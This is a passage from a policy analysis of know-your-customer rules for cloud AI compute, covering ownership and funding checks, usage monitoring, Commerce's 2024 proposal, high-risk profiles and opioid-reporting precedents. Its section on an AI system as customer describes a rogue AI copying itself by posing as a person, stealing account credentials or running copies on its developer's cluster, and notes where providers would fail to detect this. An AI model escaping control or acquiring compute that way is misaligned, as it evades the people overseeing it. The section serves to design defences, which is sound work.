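The Singapore company sells nothing, so someone must have given it the $43 million for its order. A card number or bank account identifies who paid the bill, but not where the money came from. To find that out, the provider could ask for investment agreements and bank statements, and check that the named investor made the transfer.

A customer's source of funding can reveal a sponsor who owns no shares. If the Shanghai chipmaker lent the company $43 million, or paid in advance for a finished model, it would own no shares and so pass both ownership tests. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer might lose access if it cannot explain its funding. Private investors sometimes have good reasons to avoid publicity, but they can still identify themselves to the provider in confidence.

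Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level overview of the customer's stated purpose, such as "training a language model for Southeast Asian languages". Such a statement is hard to verify, but the provider can compare it with what the customer does later. If a company says it will run a customer-service chatbot but its chip usage looks like training a large model, or if it suddenly orders far more compute than the project should need, the provider has a specific question to ask.

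### Sublessees and resellers

The Singapore company might rent the chips to someone else instead of using them, and the provider's file would then not describe the actual user. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into sublessees "where relevant". A provider can require customers to name anyone who will share the chips, and can check whether people log in from countries where the customer has no staff. These checks are weaker if the customer runs its own rental service on the provider's machines, since the provider may see only the reseller's connections.

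The Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have extended the duty to identify customers to resellers. AGORA's copy of the text treats an American reseller as a provider with the same duty, although the reseller could adopt the original provider's program instead of writing its own. The US provider would have had to ensure that any foreign reseller had a written program, and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing program, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

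It is hard to say how many companies this would have affected. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat that information as confidential. The bureau assumed that about half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller.

Katten says that the remote-access rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies from restricted countries, so a provider may need to know who a model is for as well as who is training it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centers may need to learn about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Providers can include that right in new contracts.

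### Chips, hours and patterns of use

The usage record depends less on the customer's honesty than any other part of the file. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that, to bill customers and keep machines running, providers already collect much of the information a regulator would want.

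| What the provider can observe | What it helps to show | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip type, number of chips and hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together on one job | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
| Activity and memory use on each chip | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps on what | Yes, but probably at a cost in performance |
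| Internet addresses and login times | Where the users seem to be | Yes |
| The customer's code and data | Which model the customer is training, and on what | The provider normally cannot see them |

A provider knows from the order how many chips a customer wants and how they will be connected. A customer who wants thousands of chips on a very fast network is more likely to be training a large model than one who wants the same chips in small groups. Once the work begins, patterns of network traffic and chip activity give further clues.

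Software can look for these patterns. Heim and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used a public dataset of measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Their classifier distinguished ten types of model with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on different kinds of computing jobs, in some cases from power use alone.

These results are encouraging, but they come from distinguishing types of model and don't directly show that a provider could distinguish training from inference. The researchers also ran most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, with nobody trying to hide anything. Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder still because it mixes training and inference.

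A classifier that is 95 percent accurate would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs running, of which 20 are frontier training, and its classifier mislabels 5 percent of each group. It would correctly flag 19 of the 20 training jobs, but it would also flag 49 of the other 980. Almost three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are running, use the classifier to check the declaration, and follow up where the result is uncertain. A false alarm would then lead to a phone call to the customer.

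These records do not show what a model is learning. A provider cannot tell from power use whether the training data includes virus genomes, or whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities. To find out, it would have to read the customer's code or data. Providers promise not to do this except when the law or urgent maintenance requires it, and few AI companies would rent from a provider that read their code or data.

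Confidential computing may eventually let a customer prove that it carried out a particular safety test without showing anyone the model. Many recent chips, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and can produce a signed statement about which program ran there. In 2024 Heim and colleagues described such methods as not yet fully validated in real data centers. The same technology also makes it easier for a customer to keep everything secret, so a regulator would benefit only if the rules, or the provider's contract, required the proof.

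### Decisions to grant or refuse service

Egan and Heim would also have providers record whether they granted or denied compute above the threshold. The record should show who decided, when, and on what evidence. It is mainly useful for checking the provider. If the Singapore company later turned out to belong to the Shanghai chipmaker, investigators could see whether the provider had missed the connection despite a reasonable search or had noticed it and gone ahead.

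Providers should also record refusals, since a company that fails one provider's checks may try another's. Commerce's 2024 proposal set a two-year retention period that began when an account was closed or last used, so it had no start date for applicants who were refused and never had an account. A rule could easily fix this by counting from the date of the decision.

### Commerce's identification program

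Commerce's 2024 proposal is the most detailed attempt so far to turn a list like Egan and Heim's into US law. Commerce called the provider's procedures a Customer Identification Program. It was mainly worried about hackers who rent servers under false names, so its proposal covered many more customers than a frontier AI scheme would and required less information about each.

| Part of the file | Egan and Heim | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
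| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers to verify | Those above the compute threshold | All foreign IaaS customers |
| Legal identity | Incorporation papers, registered address, articles, tax number | Business names, main address, place of incorporation |
| Directors and managers | Names and personal details | Not required |
| Beneficial owners | Names and personal details, including an identification number | Names, addresses and contact details, but no national identification number |
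| Money | Source of capital, as a risk factor | Means and source of payment |
| Purpose | High-level overview | Not required |
| Use | Total compute and changes in use | Internet address, date and time of each access |

Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome and unnecessary. That may be reasonable for a customer renting a small server, but for a $43 million order, the extra number is a trivial burden and could help officials distinguish two people with the same name.

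Before opening an account, the provider would have had to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the foreign customer's true identity, using documents, other methods such as database checks, or both. Its program would also have had to set out what it would do if it could not verify the customer, including when it would refuse the customer, restrict the account or close it. Every year the provider would have certified to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated the program and kept count of the customers it could not verify.

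A provider could have avoided most of these requirements by running an approved program to deter abuse of its services. Under such a program, the provider would look for and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents. Commerce would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and worked with other companies on detection. The exemption did not cover the separate duty to report large AI training runs.

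This makes some sense for a rule against hackers, because good detection may stop more attacks than a record of customers' names would. It would suit a scheme for frontier AI much less well, because the cloud companies most likely to qualify are the largest ones, which have the best security teams and many of the largest AI customers.

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, at a total annualized cost of between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the upper estimate of firms includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud computing. Commerce put its own cost at $409,200, but the figures it gave (two officials each spending ten hours per notification on 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour) come to $1,023,000.

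It also estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the identity and keeping the record would take 20 minutes on average. Tracing the Singapore company's ownership chain would take far longer. But even 200 hours of work at $150 an hour would cost $30,000, less than a tenth of a percent of the order. Most of the 2024 proposal's cost came from the number of small customers.

### Objections and the rule's status

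Many of the objections were about this breadth. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of businesses and to users who value their privacy. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but thought the measures would be ineffective. Some respondents to a 2021 consultation had similarly said that skilled hackers would know how to get past identity checks.

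The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, pointed out that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking American ones to prove they are American. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the group also objected to how much data providers would collect and how long they would keep it, and argued that the reports on AI training would conflict with federal privacy law.

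The point about American customers seems right. The proposal called for providers to use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claimed to be a US person, which in practice means asking every customer, millions of people in all, for a little evidence. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would also question Americans, but only the few companies that rent enough compute to train a frontier model, and they would ask those companies for much more information.

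Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were more favorable. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they considered customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but they wanted BIS to delay the parts on monitoring AI models until allies had agreed to similar rules.

As of December 2026, the rule still appears to be only a proposal. Its parts on AI training and foreign resellers were based on President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify foreign customers is based on Trump's order of January 2021, so Commerce might still be able to finalize that part. Commerce expected to require providers to comply within a year of a final rule.

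### An AI system as the customer

All of these checks assume a person or company is behind the account. Egan and Heim hoped the checks would also keep out a rogue AI system seeking compute to copy itself.

Definitions like those in the 2024 proposal cover only individuals and organizations, so an AI system could not lawfully be a customer and would have to pose as a person or organization. A capable system could easily supply some of the information in the file, such as an email address, a telephone number or a cryptocurrency wallet. Incorporation papers and a passport that match government records would be harder to supply, and a live interview with a company director harder still, although convincing fake video weakens that check.

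The more serious problem is that copying a model takes much less compute than training one. Suppose one copy runs on a single server with eight H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the server would do about 10^23 FLOP in a year:

8 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

It would need about a thousand years to reach a threshold of 10^26, so it would never trigger the full checks. Egan and Heim suggest a lower tier of light identity checks for every cloud customer, which would be much more relevant. These checks would have to cover free trials, as the 2024 proposal did, because an AI system might have no money.

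Even a strict check on new customers would not stop an AI system from using someone else's account. It might steal a customer's password, or run extra copies of itself on its own developer's cluster, where every identity document is genuine. It might also pay or persuade a person to open an account, but then the provider would at least have a record of someone the authorities could question.

To detect a stolen account, the provider would have to notice a change in behavior, such as new login locations or a sudden rise in chip-hours. It could then suspend the account. Heim and colleagues considered this highly feasible because providers already suspended accounts. They did not think providers could yet find and shut down a particular model across many accounts without looking at customers' code or data. If copies of a model were running under a dozen stolen names, the provider would probably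 have to find each account separately.

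## How government specifies a high-risk profile

Once a provider has a file on a large customer, it uses the criteria in the government's high-risk profile to decide whether to report that customer. The criteria need to be broad enough to cover customers who try to look ordinary, but not so broad that officials get hundreds of reports on companies that have done nothing wrong.

### Lists, attributes and behavior

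Egan and Heim suggest a dozen risk factors but don't rank them or say how many a customer must meet to count as high-risk. A few are based on names on government lists. Most are attributes of the company, such as where its owners live. The rest concern what the customer orders and what it does with the chips.

| Risk factor | Kind | How a provider could test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and companies | List | Compare the names of the company, its owners and its directors with the list |
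| On the Entity List | List | Do the same for every company in the ownership chain |
| Otherwise restricted from getting advanced AI chips | Attribute | Find the headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent |
| Company or owner based in a country of concern | Attribute | Check registries and owners' home addresses |
| Company or owner with significant ties to such a country | Attribute | Look at subsidiaries, lenders and main clients |
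| Board with significant ties to such a country | Attribute | Look up the directors' other posts |
| Director or senior manager now affiliated with a research institution there | Attribute | Check staff pages and recent papers, and ask for a signed declaration |
| Company from a country with very weak controls on money laundering | Attribute | Check the place of incorporation |
| Unclear source of funding | Attribute | Ask for investment agreements and bank statements |
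| Internet addresses in a country of concern | Behavior | Check login records |
| Large amounts of data going to or from such a country | Behavior | Add up network traffic by destination |
| Request for much more compute than today's leading models need | Behavior | Compare the order with published estimates |

A list of names is the easiest kind of profile to check. US companies may not do business with anyone on the sanctions list, so a provider that confirms a match must refuse the sale. But officials can only list companies they have heard of, and they may not have heard of the Singapore company, which is eight months old.

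Attributes can identify a company that isn't on any list, but several are vague. Egan and Heim don't define "significant ties", and two careful providers could disagree about a director who spends a month each year teaching in Beijing. The money-laundering factor is precise but poorly suited to AI. It uses a list from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards for banks, and in August 2023 the only countries on it were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

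A customer's behavior is harder to explain away, but much of it becomes visible only after the customer has started work, which may be late if the rental lasts only three months. IP addresses are also weak evidence, because anyone can route a connection through another country and an honest engineer may log in from Shanghai while visiting family.

Egan and Heim mention two further signs of risk under continuing monitoring instead of in the profile. One is an order that grows beyond what the stated project needs, and the other is use that departs from the stated purpose. Both seem to belong in the profile because they apply to customers from any country.

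A provider can make a rough test of whether an order fits the project. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Suppose the Singapore company says it will train a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Southeast Asian text:

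6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Allowing four times as much for trial runs gives about 3.8 × 10^23. The company's order comes to 1.2 × 10^25, about 31 times what the project should need. The excess may have an innocent explanation, such as plans for a much larger model, but the provider has good reason to ask the company about it.

### The May 2025 red flags

The closest the US government has come to publishing a high-risk profile is a list of eleven red flags in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS wrote them mainly for companies that sell AI chips, including to foreign data centers, but a cloud company could check its own customers for many of them.

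One red flag is a data center that rents out computing and cannot, or will not, affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Another is a customer who refuses to say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or whose answer is incomplete. Here the missing information is itself the warning sign. BIS also tells suppliers to look for

- a company with little or no presence online, or whose website differs suspiciously between its English and other versions
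- an address that belongs to a law office or a virtual office, or is close to that of a listed company
- a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, which may mean they are going elsewhere.

Under a separate statement in the same document, a US person who supports training an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau may need a license if they know that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq concludes that training a model for one of these companies is not a violation in itself, but a red flag that obliges the supplier to inquire further. The supplier therefore has to find out who the model is for and whether that client might use it for military or intelligence purposes. Ownership records and contracts can help identify the client, but the eventual use is much harder to establish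 because a cloud company normally cannot see the customer's data. BIS warns suppliers against deliberate ignorance and suggests that they get a written assurance from any data center that rents out computing.

These red flags would need changes before they could serve as a reporting profile. The first is that a customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began. This is true of every company founded since then, including Elon Musk's xAI. That does little harm if the only consequence is another question to the customer, but if each red flag led to a report, officials would receive reports on every new AI company.

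The profile also depends on which countries the government chooses. The November 2026 remote-access rule tests for headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, while a January 2026 BIS rule uses a list of eight countries.

### Suspicious orders of opioids

Companies that supply prescription drugs to pharmacies have long had a similar duty to report suspicious orders of opioids and other controlled drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The regulation's examples are orders of unusual size, orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern, and orders of unusual frequency. The government has never defined these numerically. In a letter to pharmacy regulators, DEA (2026) explains that each distributor decides whether to set thresholds and how high to set them.

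*City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, describes the limits that the three largest drug distributors chose for pharmacy orders. AmerisourceBergen let a pharmacy order up to three times its monthly average over the previous four months. Cardinal Health grouped pharmacies by size and allowed four times the group's average. McKesson set the limit at a multiple of the pharmacy's past purchases.

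A limit based on a customer's own history rises as the customer buys more. If a distributor recalculated AmerisourceBergen's formula every month, a pharmacy that had been ordering 10,000 pills a month could order 29,000 the next month, 44,000 the month after and 69,000 the month after that without exceeding its limit. A cloud company that looked only for sudden jumps in a customer's use could miss a large build-up in the same way.

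The distributors also raised limits directly. Keenan found that they often did this when a pharmacy was close to its limit, and that an AmerisourceBergen employee warned such pharmacies so they could ask for an increase. Even so, one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, placed 775 orders that exceeded its limit between 2007 and 2011, and AmerisourceBergen reported 16 of them.

Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor, used a stricter test. Its computer held an order if the order took a pharmacy above its highest monthly total of the previous six months, or if the pharmacy was ordering unusually often. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, get a list of everything it had dispensed in the past month and verify its explanation. Pillard (2017) recounts in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, another appeals court opinion, that staff instead deleted some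 held orders and filled others after cutting them to a normal size. One pharmacy explained its large oxycodone orders by saying that it served two small nursing homes, and there is no record that anyone at Masters asked for their names.

DEA revoked Masters' registration to sell controlled drugs, and the court upheld the decision. Masters argued that its computer only picked out orders that might turn out to be suspicious, but the court accepted DEA's view that an order departing from a six-month trend is suspicious unless the distributor investigates and dispels the suspicion. The court also rejected Masters' claim that only size, pattern and frequency could make an order suspicious. Under the regulation, suspicious orders "include" those that are unusual in these ways, so DEA could consider other signs, such as a pharmacy where most customers paid cash.

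McKesson paid the largest penalty, $150 million in 2017, after paying $13.25 million for similar violations in 2008. The Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* states that the company processed more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado over five years and reported 16 as suspicious. Most of those orders were presumably ordinary, so a finding by DEA (2017) is better evidence of underreporting. At one distribution center in Massachusetts, McKesson handled thousands of opioid orders more than ten times the average size and reported none.

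Courts have disagreed about how much the duty requires. The trial judge in the Huntington case thought the three large distributors only had to avoid pharmacies that were effectively part of the illegal market, and found that they had substantially complied. In October 2025, the appeals court held that the distributors had to examine every order, and sent the case back for reconsideration on that basis.

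Few of the reports that distributors did send were much use to DEA headquarters. DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, found that a central database for them held reports from only 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. Most companies sent theirs to DEA's field offices, which never uploaded them.

### Fixed rules or judgment

Many people in the drug industry considered the term "suspicious orders" vague and impractical, according to Fortune (2017). A fixed rule would avoid this problem. If the profile refers to companies headquartered in a D:5 country, two providers should reach the same answer about a customer, and an inspector can check it. But people can plan around a fixed rule, as the Shanghai chipmaker could by selling 1 percent of its holding company.

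Opioid distributors had fixed numerical limits, so vagueness doesn't explain most of what went wrong. The distributors wrote the limits themselves and could raise them whenever a good customer came close to exceeding them. Masters' staff ignored theirs. Who sets the limits and who can override them probably matters more than how precise they are. Slides by Cardinal Health (2024) explain that, under a 2022 settlement with state and local governments, its sales departments may no longer set thresholds or take part in decisions about them. A cloud company could likewise bar a manager who earns a commission on a $43 million order from taking part in the decision on whether the customer matches the high-risk profile.

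For AI computing, it seems best for government to write the basic criteria as fixed rules and let providers use their judgment only to report additional customers. A provider that thinks a match is mistaken could still explain why, but would have to keep a record.

Government can also choose whether a single criterion is enough to match the profile or whether weaker signs are added up into a score. Being on the Entity List is a good candidate for a criterion that is enough by itself. A recent founding date is too weak for that, but it might matter alongside unclear funding. A score could give one point for a recent founding date and two for unclear funding, and a customer with three points would match the profile.

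Nobody has enough confirmed cases to work out the weights for a risk score. Scores also tend to count the same fact several times. A company with a Chinese parent will often have Chinese board members, Chinese internet addresses and a lot of data going to China, and a score would count these as four warnings even though they all reflect the company's ownership. A simpler method is to require two signs of different kinds, such as one about money and one about computing use.

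### Published or confidential

If the government publishes the profile, honest customers can prepare their documents and outsiders can check whether the criteria are fair, but dishonest customers can learn how to avoid a match. The 2022 opioid settlement prohibits distributors from giving pharmacies specific information about their thresholds or how they calculate them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In a comment to the California Board of Pharmacy, a critic complained that a pharmacy whose orders exceed a secret threshold loses its supply of all controlled drugs and is reported to the government. Thresholds can also affect patients who need buprenorphine, a controlled drug that treats opioid addiction. In 2023 DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services told distributors to examine their thresholds carefully so that these patients could get it without undue delay.

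A profile for AI computing could be mostly public. Keeping the criteria on headquarters or ownership secret would gain little, since any competent evader would guess them. Secrecy makes more sense for exact cutoffs on behavior, such as how far an order may exceed the needs of the stated project. But the government would have to give every provider these cutoffs, and AmerisourceBergen's warnings to its pharmacies suggest that some customers would hear about them.

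### A sample profile

Under a profile written along these lines, a customer above the compute threshold would match if any of the following were true:

1. The customer, a company in its ownership chain, an owner or a director is on the sanctions list or the Entity List.
2. The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or the provider cannot find out where the headquarters is.
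3. At least two of these apply:
   - The customer cannot document where the money for the order came from.
   - People or companies in a D:5 country or Macau own at least 25 percent of the customer, can appoint its board or supplied most of its funding.
   - A director or senior manager currently works for the military or intelligence services of such a country, or for a research institution on the Entity List.
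   - The order is more than ten times what the stated project needs.
   - The customer's use has departed from its stated purpose for two weeks, and it has given no explanation that the provider could verify.

Nobody's nationality, birthplace or ethnic origin would count toward a match.

**The Singapore company** tells the provider that a Cayman Islands holding company owns half of it, but will not say who owns the holding company. The provider cannot determine where the ultimate parent is, so the company matches under the second criterion. It also matches under the third, because it cannot document its funding and its order is 31 times what its project needs. Hiding the Shanghai chipmaker does not help it avoid a match, though disclosing its owners would have produced one under the first criterion, because the chipmaker is on the Entity List.

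**A drug-discovery company in Boston** rents 6,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model of protein structures. Its founder was born in Wuhan, has a Chinese passport and still writes papers with former colleagues at a university there that is not on the Entity List. Two well-known American venture funds paid for the order, and the pattern of use looks like the training run the company described. The company does not match the high-risk profile, but a nervous provider might well have reported it if the profile had referred only to "significant ties" to China.

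A software company in Texas has only American owners and well-documented funding. It orders 48,000 chips for a customer-service chatbot that should need about 2,000. For the first three weeks, traffic between the machines looks like one large training run, and the company won't discuss it. The company matches the high-risk profile on the size of its order and on how it uses the chips. The most likely explanation is that it is building a large model and doesn't want competitors to know.

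### Most matches would be mistaken

Suppose the scheme covers 20,000 large customers, of whom 20 are of real concern. Suppose also that the profile correctly flags 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, which would be very good performance for a test of this kind. The profile would flag 18 customers correctly and about 400 of the other 19,980 wrongly, so only about 1 in 23 matches would be right.

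Suppose the government adds a second criterion, such as undocumented funding, which 80 percent of the customers of concern and 10 percent of the others meet, whether or not they meet the original profile. The effect depends on whether a customer must meet both tests or just one.

| Test | Correct matches | Mistaken matches | Share that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original profile only | 18 | 400 | 1 in 23 |
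| Both the profile and the second criterion | 14 | 40 | 1 in 4 |
| Either one | 20 | 2,358 | 1 in 120 |

Requiring both removes 90% of the mistaken matches but misses six customers of concern instead of two. Accepting either would find almost all of these customers, but officials would have to pick them out from nearly 2,400 files.

Requiring both criteria helps this much only because they are independent. If the original profile was Chinese ownership and the second criterion was Chinese internet addresses, many innocent customers who met one would also meet the other. If half of them did, there would still be 200 mistaken matches, and only about 1 match in 15 would be correct. Combining ownership with funding or order size should therefore work better than adding more signs of foreign ties.

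Nobody knows how many customers of concern there are. If there were 5 instead of 20, only about 1 match in 90 under the original profile would be correct. The total number of customers is easier to control. Far fewer than 20,000 companies rent enough compute to train a frontier model. If there were 100, the same profile would wrongly flag two of them, and one official could call both in a morning. False matches become a serious problem if the government lowers the threshold to the level of the remote-access rule, and how serious depends on how many people it hires to review matches.

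### Revising the profile

The parts of a profile go out of date at different speeds. The government changes the sanctions and Entity lists throughout the year, so providers should recheck their large customers whenever a list changes. Any cutoff based on the compute of leading models probably needs review every six months. The ownership criteria could stay the same for longer, unless evaders find a way around them.

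Egan and Heim want regular reviews involving government agencies, industry and foreign partners, and suggest that a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee could supply technical advice. Providers can tell which criteria flag harmless customers, and intelligence agencies know which front companies are active. But providers would like fewer reports, and agencies have little reason to worry about the burden on innocent customers, so outside researchers could help balance these biases.

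The best evidence would be what happened to earlier matches. If 300 customers matched because of where a director worked, and officials investigated them all and had no concerns about any, that criterion should probably be dropped. To learn this, officials need to keep all the reports in one place, which DEA did not do, and record how each case ended.

Finding out whom the profile misses is much harder. In the example, 2 customers of concern are among the roughly 19,600 who did not match. If officials investigated 200 of these at random, they would have about a 2 percent chance of finding either. They would learn more by starting from cases that come to light in other ways, such as a prosecution or a tip from an employee, and checking whether the customer would have matched the profile and, if not, why.

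### Nationality and affiliation

A profile based on foreign ties could easily single out people with foreign names. Many AI researchers in the United States were born or educated in China, and many still have relatives, co-authors or former employers there. Egan and Heim's factors include owners with "significant ties" to a country of concern and managers affiliated with its research institutions. Someone with an ordinary academic career could fit that description.

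This worry has a recent precedent. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that also led to charges against university scientists, often for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Several of the cases collapsed. The department ended the program in 2022 and acknowledged that the program had contributed to a perception that officials treated people with ties to China differently.

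One reply is that a profile can test companies instead of people. The May 2025 red flags cover where a company or its parent has its headquarters, not anyone's nationality. Headquarters location is also the better security test, because a company based in China has to obey the Chinese government wherever its directors were born. Providers would still need nationality and birth dates to distinguish people with the same name, but the rule could forbid any other use of them, as the sample profile does. Affiliation is harder to defend as a test. Asking about a current job at a military laboratory seems reasonable, but a degree from 2009 or a jointly written paper is very weak evidence of who controls a company.

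Supporters can also point out that a report, unlike a ban, lets the customer keep using the chips. Egan and Heim explicitly do not propose extending export controls on cloud computing beyond companies on the Entity List. They want the government to use KYC to learn what risks Chinese customers pose before it restricts more of them.

That reply depends on how providers behave. A cloud company that finds reports expensive or embarrassing may quietly turn away customers who look likely to match, and a small company with a Chinese founder might never learn why it was refused. The rule could state that a match alone is no reason to refuse service, and officials could compare refusals with matches to see whether providers comply. Some unfairness would still remain, because a headquarters test covers every retailer and games company in China that rents enough compute, and most of them are presumably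 of no military interest.

### A dangerous project at home

A profile based on foreign ties would do little to identify a dangerous American project. Only two of Egan and Heim's twelve factors, unclear funding and an exceptionally large order, are likely to apply to a company with American owners, staff and users.

The sample profile does a little better, since it flagged the Texas company. But it did so because the company's use didn't fit its stated purpose. Suppose the company had said truthfully that it was training the largest model it could afford, and had no plans to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its order and use would then have fitted its stated purpose, and the profile would not have flagged it.

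Egan and Heim's factor for orders of computing power well above what today's leading models need might flag such a company. But because it measures only size, it would flag even the most careful developer that attempted a much larger training run, and miss a careless one that used efficient methods on fewer chips.

For domestic risks, it would make more sense for providers to report every customer above the frontier threshold to the government than to match customers against a profile. There are perhaps a hundred such customers, so officials could talk to each of them. This would also serve Egan and Heim's other aim, a census of frontier developers, without labeling anyone high-risk.

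Egan and Heim suggest that if the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies became law, providers could, before granting access, ask for confirmation that a customer follows safe development practices. A high-risk profile could then include customers who refuse to answer or who have no plan for testing dangerous capabilities. A cloud company can check that such a plan exists, but it lacks the expertise and the access to the model that it would need to judge whether the plan is good.

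## From a matching customer to a filed report

When a customer matches the high-risk profile, someone at the provider has to check the match, since most matches will be mistakes. Egan and Heim would have providers assess their customers and report the ones who fit the profile, but they don't describe how to check a match. One workable procedure has six steps, though nobody has tested it and the time limits are guesses at what a large cloud company could manage.

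| Step | Who decides | Time limit | What goes on file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Screening software | Day 0 | The criterion, the data behind it and the version of the profile |
| First review | Compliance analyst | Day 2 | Whether the data is correct and concerns this customer |
| Questions to the customer | Compliance analyst | Day 9 | Each question, answer and document |
| Decision | Senior compliance officer | Day 12 | Report or no report, with reasons |
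| Filing | The same officer | Day 15 | A copy of the report and its evidence |
| Follow-up | The unit | First reply by day 25 | The unit's questions, the provider's answers and any change in service |

### Reviewing a match

For the Singapore company, the software raises an alert as soon as a salesperson enters the order for 4,000 chips, because the company has not said where its ultimate parent is. For other customers, the alert may come months after the sale, when the government adds a name to a list or the customer's use of the chips changes.

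The clock should start with the alert. If it started only when the provider felt sure, a slow review would postpone the deadline.

The analyst first checks for simple errors. A director may only share a name with someone on the sanctions list, or a clerk may have typed Macau instead of Monaco. The analyst can close matches like these alone. If the facts are correct, the analyst shouldn't close a match just because the customer seems respectable. Undocumented funding leaves the most room for judgment, because someone has to decide whether the papers are good enough.

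The Singapore company's data is correct, so the analyst asks the founder who owns the Cayman Islands holding company, where the $43 million came from, and why the project needs 31 times as much compute as its description suggests. A company that has the documents can send them within a week. After that, the provider should treat failure to send them as a refusal, because otherwise a customer could keep the review open indefinitely by promising to send them later. The founder answers that the investors value their privacy and that the company may train larger models later, so the senior compliance officer decides to report the company.

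Suppose instead that another customer with the same order had mistyped its model's size as 8 billion parameters when it was 80 billion. The order would be about three times what the project needs, well below the sample profile's limit of ten times. The officer would decide not to report and write a short note with the criterion, the explanation, the document that confirmed it (perhaps a contract with the customer's own client), and any change that would reopen the case. A second person should sign the note, because nobody outside the company is likely to see it soon.

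FinCEN (2025) told banks that they need not document a decision not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough if they do. This is sensible for a bank that clears thousands of alerts a month. A cloud company with a few dozen matches a year has time to write a page on each, and without those pages an inspector would have trouble identifying reports the company should have filed but didn't.

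After filing, the provider should send an update if the customer's owners, funding or use change, and another when the rental ends. Fixed intervals work less well. Under FinCEN's optional timetable for continuing suspicious activity, the first report is due on day 30 and the next on day 150, two months after a 90-day rental would have ended.

### A sample report

An official who has never heard of the customer should be able to read the report and decide what to do next. Suppose the provider had let the Singapore company run a five-day trial on 200 chips before the main order.

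| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Customer | Private company, registered in Singapore eight months ago; tax number and directors' details attached |
| Owners | Founder, 30 percent; five investors, 4 percent each; Cayman Islands holding company, 50 percent, owners not disclosed |
| Compute requested | 4,000 H100s in Virginia for 90 days; 63 million TPP; about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization; $43 million |
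| Compute used | 200 H100s for five days; about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Criteria met | Headquarters of ultimate parent unknown; funding undocumented; order more than ten times the stated need |
| Evidence | Registry extract; founder's email declining to name the owners; payment record from a Cayman Islands account; calculation of the project's compute needs |
| Provider's assessment | Moderate concern. An undisclosed backer probably controls the funding. No evidence found of where the backer is. The founder's wish for privacy could be genuine. |
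| Action taken | Trial ended on schedule; main order on hold; customer told that the ownership review is incomplete |

The provider doesn't know that a Shanghai chipmaker owns half of the holding company. Officials might know if the holding company has turned up in an export investigation, so the provider has good reason to name every company in the chain and attach the documents. For American customers, the provider's ownership chart may be the only one officials can get, because FinCEN made its exemption for US-formed companies permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

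The assessment is the most useful field and the easiest to fill with boilerplate. It should separate what the provider has confirmed from what it suspects, and include any innocent explanation the provider considers plausible. Otherwise officials can't tell a customer who alarmed an experienced reviewer from one who only left part of a form blank.

### The 2024 duty to report AI training

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) contained a different reporting duty, which did not require suspicion. A US provider would have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Such capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, automating denial-of-service attacks and tricking people into giving up passwords.

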